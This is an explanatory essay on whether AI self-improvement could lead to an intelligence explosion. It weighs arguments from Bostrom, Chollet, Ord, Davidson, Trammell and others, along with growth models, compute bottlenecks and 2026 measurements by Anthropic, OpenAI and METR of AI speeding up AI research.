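Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each extra unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the AI does the work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is singular growth.

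Bostrom offers several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers might copy a human brain into a computer and then quickly simplify the copy, or they might give an AI far more to read or more hardware to run on. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue for long. Bostrom also suggests that a single brilliant insight might produce superintelligence, but he gives no evidence that there is one to be found.

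Bostrom relied on Moore's law to support his crucial claim that recalcitrance falls. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that effort has risen steeply, and that recalcitrance has therefore risen too.

This confuses the effort for each doubling with the effort for each added transistor. The effort for each doubling rose 18-fold, but each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Over more than twenty doublings, the effort for each added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. So the recalcitrance of hardware, as Bostrom defines it, fell steeply, almost as he had assumed. Thorstad's better objection is that a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as intelligent, and Bostrom can't answer that with Moore's law.

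### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

Walsh expected in 2017 that AI would exceed human ability in thirty or forty years, so he argues only against the runaway. One argument he considers among the strongest is that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn. A program that gets better at recognising speech doesn't thereby get better at designing learning programs. People had by then made all the improvements in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, through hard work. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners, and measured IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

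But AI research is also a task, so if human-level AI can do what AI researchers do, it can work on learning methods too. In 2017 Walsh could say that no AI system had contributed to this work, but by 2026 that was no longer true. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account in May, Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. Writing code is only part of the research, so Walsh's distinction still matters, but machines now do some of the work that only people used to do.

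Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Human intelligence is one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and nothing marks it as the place where a runaway begins. People also may not be clever enough to build a machine that could start one. The usual answer is that the human level matters because people now do the research, and once machines can do it, its pace no longer depends on the number of people. The threshold would then be the ability of a good AI researcher, and machines could approach it gradually, one task at a time.

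### Intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017 Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to the summary in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that our surroundings now limit our intelligence more than our brains do. If so, improving the brain alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

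Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that every intelligence must be specialised. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the average includes worlds with no patterns, while our world has plenty.

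Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. Under an old rule, the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for any bias and does only slightly worse than a guess of 50 percent if the coin is fair. It is therefore more general than a rule that always predicts the same bias, and a person who can also spot repeating sequences is more general still. The theorem doesn't prevent machines from becoming even more general.

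Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language. He took this as evidence that much of human intelligence is stored in civilisation. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the board game Go, which people learn from centuries of accumulated play. The program AlphaGo started from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play far better than any person, using no human games. Go is an easy case, though, because the program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear.

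Language models weaken Chollet's argument in another way. If civilisation stores much of our intelligence in writing, a company can train a machine on a large part of that writing in months. Chollet also wrote in 2017 that AI systems were extremely specialised, for example in playing Go or sorting pictures, which is no longer true.

Chollet added that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself (Mind Matters, 2018). This is true, but it concerns individuals working alone. No one could build an airliner alone either, yet companies build them every week. AI laboratories already employ thousands of people, and they could add millions of copies of an AI system.

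Recent progress has not weakened Chollet's claim that a system's surroundings limit how fast it improves. In *François Chollet*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part makes another the bottleneck. A machine that had read everything would still have to run experiments to learn what nobody has written down.

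### Who has to prove what

The psychologist Steven Pinker, also writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 and quoted by Walsh, saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to picture a future isn't evidence that it is likely or even possible. When he was a child, people pictured domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, none of which arrived.

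Pinker is right that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it will happen, but he lists only predictions that failed. People also imagined video calls and trips to the Moon, and both came true. His objection was stronger in 2008, when believers in the singularity had little evidence beyond hardware trends. They now have measurements of AI progress, and critics have to explain why those measurements are misleading.

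Thorstad's first reason is a more careful version of Pinker's. He calls a claim extraordinary if it deserves a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 1 percent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the singularity is coming as if it isn't. They should raise their estimate to about 9 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent should move to about 71 percent on the same evidence. Much of the disagreement between believers and doubters may therefore come from their starting estimates.

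How likely a singularity seems at the outset depends on what one compares it with. It looks very unlikely next to ordinary forecasts of imminent upheaval. The commenter under *Summary* who defended accelerating models compares it instead with the long history of the world economy, in which growth rates have risen over the centuries, and finds further acceleration unsurprising. Neither comparison is clearly right, because growth stopped following the historical pattern in the twentieth century, and the forecasts of upheaval that failed had no working technology behind them.

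Dan Williams, a writer on philosophy and AI, starts from the same low prior. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Pinker among those who share it. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly. They don't dismiss it as fancy auto-complete or assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine couldn't have. But they doubt three forecasts for the next few years: that AI will automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards.

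Williams knows of no argument that decisively refutes these forecasts. He thinks the best arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven and changes in society more gradual, but AI would still develop in the direction they describe. A low starting probability doesn't settle what to do either. Someone who ends up at 9 percent thinks a singularity is unlikely, but few governments would ignore a 9 percent chance of losing control of events. Williams concludes that sceptics must allow that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

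## How much computing power and time each round of improvement needs

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and the tests take time. The usual equations for an intelligence explosion leave this out. They assume that a larger AI workforce has more ideas and that these improve the software straight away. If chips or time ran short, millions of AI researchers might speed up progress far less than the equations imply.

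### Why new ideas need experiments

Researchers usually can't tell by thinking alone whether a change to a neural network will make it better, so they train one version with the change and one without, and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10 percent. AI systems doing research would also run on chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between running more of these systems and running more experiments.

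More researchers might still make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas early and testing at a small scale first, so that they learn more from each hour of computing. But they might soon have far more good ideas than they could test, and extra researchers would then add almost nothing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this second possibility one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

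Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the result however much there is of the other. A common formula for research effort, here with equal weight on both inputs, is:

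E = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. Suppose both start at 1, so E is 1, and then L grows without limit while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero and E levels off at (½)^(1/ρ). The table shows this limit for several values of σ.

| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
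|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In the case Davidson's note discusses, where ρ is −0.2 (σ about 0.83), even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. The table also shows why we need to know how strongly chips and researchers complement each other, not only that they do. At a σ of 0.5, the shortage of chips would prevent almost any acceleration, while at 0.9 other limits would probably matter first.

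### Two opposite estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data include staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training.

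Over those years, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests it can replace labour. When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they found a σ of 2.58, meaning that each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in computing power per employee. On this estimate, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

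Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close in size to a leading model's training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This change gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion.

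If σ is exactly 1, between these cases, extra researchers always help, but each doubling of their number counts for less. If computing power carries two-thirds of the weight, r has to be above 3 for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill found that all their estimates would fall short under this assumption.

It isn't clear which of the two estimates to believe. The data on raw computing power are better. But if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously.

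Both estimates also depend on a rough guess. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies experiments took nine times as much computing power as final training, though it counts all training that didn't directly shape a public product as experiments. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed a constant number of experiments.

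Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis without 2024, with only recent years and with DeepMind alone, and still got substitutes in one version and complements in the other. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the σ estimate for raw computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it changes the finding from substitutes to complements. In the formula above, a σ of 0.89 would limit the increase in research effort to roughly 300 times. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls these findings inconclusive.

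### Learning from small experiments

The disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full run needs. Researchers already train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large model will perform. Chan and colleagues point out that very small models are sometimes enough for this, and think more research could plausibly improve the predictions.

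In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, shrinking experiments a thousandfold multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and a growing workforce then runs short again. To avoid this, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. More efficient software doesn't remove the shortage either, because it lets a company train a more capable model on its training chips as well as get more out of its experimental chips. An experiment that keeps up with the leading model therefore still takes the same share of the company's computing power.

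Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, looked at past discoveries and concluded that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. A commenter on the piece disagreed. Three of the largest advances in the study were a design that uses only part of the network for each token, a way of saving memory when a model writes text, and the transformer. According to the commenter, researchers found all three in experiments that would each take about an hour on one H100 chip. Ten million experiments of that size would use about as much computing power as one leading training run.

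These claims may be compatible, because a small experiment may be enough to discover a good idea without showing how valuable it will be in a large model. For an AI workforce with millions of ideas, picking out the best few could take the most computing power. The commenter argues that careful analysis of small experiments might make it possible to identify the best ideas, and that Josephson's study didn't test this.

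Cunningham and colleagues report a related finding by Gundlach and others that better algorithms for the main phase of training cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models, but by about 2.5 a year for the largest. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 100. A software explosion would then stop until the company had more chips.

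But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Companies expected to have more computing power each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

The randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill call for would be the most direct test, but they would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

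### Why shrinking rounds matter

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for results. A new AI system can't help design its successor until it exists, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term also used in studying populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

He compares the process to the howl from a microphone placed near its own speaker. The sound has to reach the microphone before the speaker can repeat it more loudly. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough that we can treat the rise as smooth. In AI research a step may last months, and ignoring that delay changes the answer.

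In the growth equation dX/dt = g·X^φ, every gain feeds back instantly. If φ is 2 and both X and g start at 1, X reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gain instead arrives only at the end of each unit of time, X goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but X is still finite after any number of rounds.

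Ord proves that capability growing in rounds becomes infinite at a finite date only under two conditions. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time, and the gains must add up to more than any fixed amount, so that capability doesn't level off. Even a huge gain in each round can't make up for rounds that don't shrink fast enough, but when rounds do shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is enough.

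Suppose every round doubles capability, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this with a case in which no round can take less than a month.

| Round | Capability afterwards | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
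| 4 | 16 | 11.25 months | 11.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 11.6 months | 12.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 12 months | 17.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 12 months | 27.5 months |

If rounds have no minimum length, infinitely many fit into the first year, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. With a one-month minimum, growth speeds up for the first few rounds and then settles into an exponential that doubles every month. Capability stays finite but still rises about 4,000-fold a year, provided each round doubles it.

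Rounds can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity. If successive rounds take 6 months, 6/2 months, 6/3 months and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Yet about 12,000 rounds would fit into the first five years, and by then each would take about 21 minutes, which would hardly feel different from a singularity to the people living through it.

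Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, and sketches what he thinks is a plausible course for an explosion:

- At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at today's sort of pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and progress continues as a much faster exponential.
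- Finally, capability approaches some limit and levels off.

The limit might come from the laws of physics, but it could come much earlier if silicon chips or neural networks have less room for improvement than some unknown alternative, or if there is no training data for certain skills. Ord's sequence also assumes that each round improves capability by a constant percentage. If the percentage kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

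### From seconds to decades

AI could improve itself in many ways, and Ord's examples take anywhere from seconds to decades. The quickest is rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Designing a better method for the main phase of training takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, might take decades.

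The fastest rounds of improvement probably achieve the least. An AI system could rewrite the software around its model thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. The speed of sustained progress therefore depends on how short a round can be while still producing large gains, and for now many such rounds involve training a new model.

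Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. This is a problem for their estimate that progress could become ten times faster in 17 months. In that calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, the AI workforce would get better much less often than the calculation assumes.

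Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson presents as a rough research note, concludes that retraining slows the loop but doesn't stop it. A company can use better software to train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in less time. Davidson estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time, which it can do with a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer.

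The delay is proportionally larger if the pace would otherwise accelerate quickly. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality, so one more doubling for training would add nearly 40 percent to the work needed. If the pace doubled after a single doubling of software quality, the extra one would double the work.

That reasoning assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. The table shows how long his equations take to reach infinity.

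| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Here, retraining makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter before it begins, or companies can improve their systems a lot without retraining them.

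Ord's theorem implies that none of these equations could reach infinity unless training runs shrank to almost nothing, and Ord expects the runs to reach a minimum length instead. The times are more useful for comparing the cases than as forecasts. Davidson's argument also depends on being able to spread training over more chips at once. Halving the computation in a training run doesn't necessarily halve the time, because some calculations have to wait for others.

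Companies can avoid some retraining by fine-tuning a finished model, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues mention these options but say that it is unclear how much they can achieve and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research.

### Work that more researchers can't share

Adding workers often can't shorten a round of improvement. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then probably start again.

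Standard models set no limit on how far extra researchers can speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a project can usefully employ only a limited number of researchers at any moment. Suppose a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can only divide its work among 200,000. Doubling the number of researchers would then achieve nothing until the company found a better way to organise them.

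Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making any one chain faster. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trying every possible model at once would not remove the limit. A model with 10 trillion connections, each set to either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and a device that could store them all would be so large that light would take longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

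Better tools can raise the limit, and Trammell mentions Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an early example. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard models are right.
- If it rises faster than the technology itself improves but more slowly than the workforce grows, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
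- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

An r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. But if r is below 1, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either, so existing estimates remain useful. He still expects that automating research will probably lead to an explosion of technology, and says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit might rise. One way to find out would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and see at what group size extra agents stop helping.

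AI systems doing research have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, which could sharply raise the limit on how far the work can be divided, though only once, when AI first takes over. Each copy could also become more intelligent, which doesn't require dividing up the work. At present, the copies' similarity to one another is a severe weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects companies to learn to make AI systems more varied than human teams.

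### A decade of progress each year

Slow experiments and a minimum length for each round make infinite growth very unlikely, but Ord warns that this doesn't make self-improvement safe or its pace manageable. If AI made progress ten times faster and the speed-up stopped there, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. An AI company's deliberations, safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up nearly as much.

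A shortage of chips does not necessarily rule this out either. If σ were 0.83, as in Davidson's example, research could still become about 30 times faster. But by the same formula, an only slightly lower σ, below about 0.77, would keep the speed-up under ten times.

Training time is a more immediate obstacle. When Davidson wrote in March 2025, leading companies usually took one to two years to go from one frontier model to the next. A tenfold speed-up would mean a new model every five to ten weeks, which is shorter than a three-month training run. To reach even that pace, companies would have to shorten their training runs or make much more of their progress without them.

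## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies now use their own systems in much of their research, and some have begun to publish figures on that use. The figures available by late 2026 leave little doubt that AI does a large share of the work. It is harder to tell how much this has sped up progress, and harder still to tell whether the gains are large enough to sustain the acceleration.

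### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, separates engineering, such as writing code and running training, from research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI has taken over more of the engineering than of the research. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before the company released its coding tool in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

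Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs wouldn't speed up fiftyfold. But on this kind of task, where each change can be clearly scored, AI now achieves much more than a skilled person does in a day.

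Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments when researchers working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But those were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

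In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The stronger model performs worse when trained on the weak model's answers than when trained on correct ones, and Anthropic measured how much of that gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

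Chan and colleagues cite more recent measurements from Anthropic, in which the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This share is a more useful measure than a count of lines of code because it concerns finished work. It still depends on what Anthropic counts as a piece of work and as high-level supervision, and another company might define these differently.

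OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. Before June, the company's AI agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

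However, an hour of an agent's running time is not worth an hour of a researcher's time. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than one would expect from these figures alone.

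### Why a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

The table shows how much faster a team would become if AI took over part of its work and people still did the rest at their old pace, with the steps done one after another.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 4 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 1.6 times | 2 times |
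| 80 percent | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 95 percent | 3.5 times | 20 times |

Claude writes 80 percent of the code, but engineers' work doesn't belong in the 80 percent row, because they also plan, review and discuss. If writing code used to take half of their time, an AI that instantly writes four-fifths of it saves them 40 percent of their time and makes them at most 1.7 times faster. They also have new work to do. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

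In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce extra code of very little value.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, draws the opposite conclusion from the eightfold rise in code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa considered implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally to a researcher's output, and researchers keep dividing their time equally between them, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

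If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and the other work used to take half the time, researchers could never have used more than twice as much code. They added eight times as much code, so either the other work is a weaker bottleneck than that or a lot of the code was optional. A comment on Kwa's post supports the second explanation. AI lets a team test more product ideas easily, but the team may find good ones only about as often as before.

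Even if researchers really do work faster, AI progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster to double the pace of progress. It also estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of about 8, and that Anthropic's own statements imply about 40. The last column below shows how much a fourfold gain in researchers' speed would accelerate progress under each estimate, assuming that each further doubling of their speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

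| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times faster |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times faster |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times faster |

The same productivity gain could therefore mean that a year brings nearly two years of progress or less than sixteen months of it.

### What researchers say and what trials have found

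The fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, though still large. Redwood Research doubts the figure. METR (2026) reviewed a separate staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

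People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may be unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is a poor guide to their effect today, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

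Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that AI now speeds developers up, but many developers no longer want to do certain tasks without it. This makes a fair trial difficult, because the measured gain will be too small if they leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

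Researchers' descriptions of their work are more informative than their estimates. Anthropic published remarks from its employees' internal discussions. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Another had not written any code for about five months. A third thought people's remaining advantage was seeing the bigger picture. One described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, but they fit the other evidence that AI has taken over much more of the work of carrying out research than of deciding what to research.

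### Whether AI has been improving faster

If AI were speeding up AI research, measures of AI ability should be rising faster than before, and they are. METR's time horizon used to double every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this is growth of roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, a doubling every 3.2 months.

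The latest measurements are too imprecise to show whether the trend is still getting steeper. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours. The result also depends on how reliable the system has to be. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks it completes half the time but roughly on it for tasks it completes 80 percent of the time.

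The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that the time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster later that year. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

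In April 2024, AI wrote very little of the companies' code, so the acceleration that began then must have come mainly from a new method that people invented. A later acceleration could have a similar cause, which makes it hard to use the trends as evidence of a feedback loop.

The top score on the index rose quickly again in November 2026. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later.

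One or two records can't establish a new trend, because a company can get a sudden jump by training a larger model. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above it, which might mean that Mythos Preview was simply larger. Ramez Naam, who asked in a September 2026 post where the intelligence explosion was, had tried converting Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's public scale, with Claude's help, and got a smaller jump for Mythos Preview. At least one older model in his chart doesn't match its published score, so the conversion may contain errors, but he has a point that a company's own version of a test may favour its own models.

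### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside investigation so far, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The investigators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The investigation ran from August to October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

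Most of that earlier period came after the acceleration of April 2024, so the doubling is in addition to the gain from reasoning models. It also includes models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the trend, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

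The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

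METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the figure Redwood Research's conversion gives for a fourfold gain in researchers' speed, and well above the figure Anthropic's gives.

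Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check it. METR says that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

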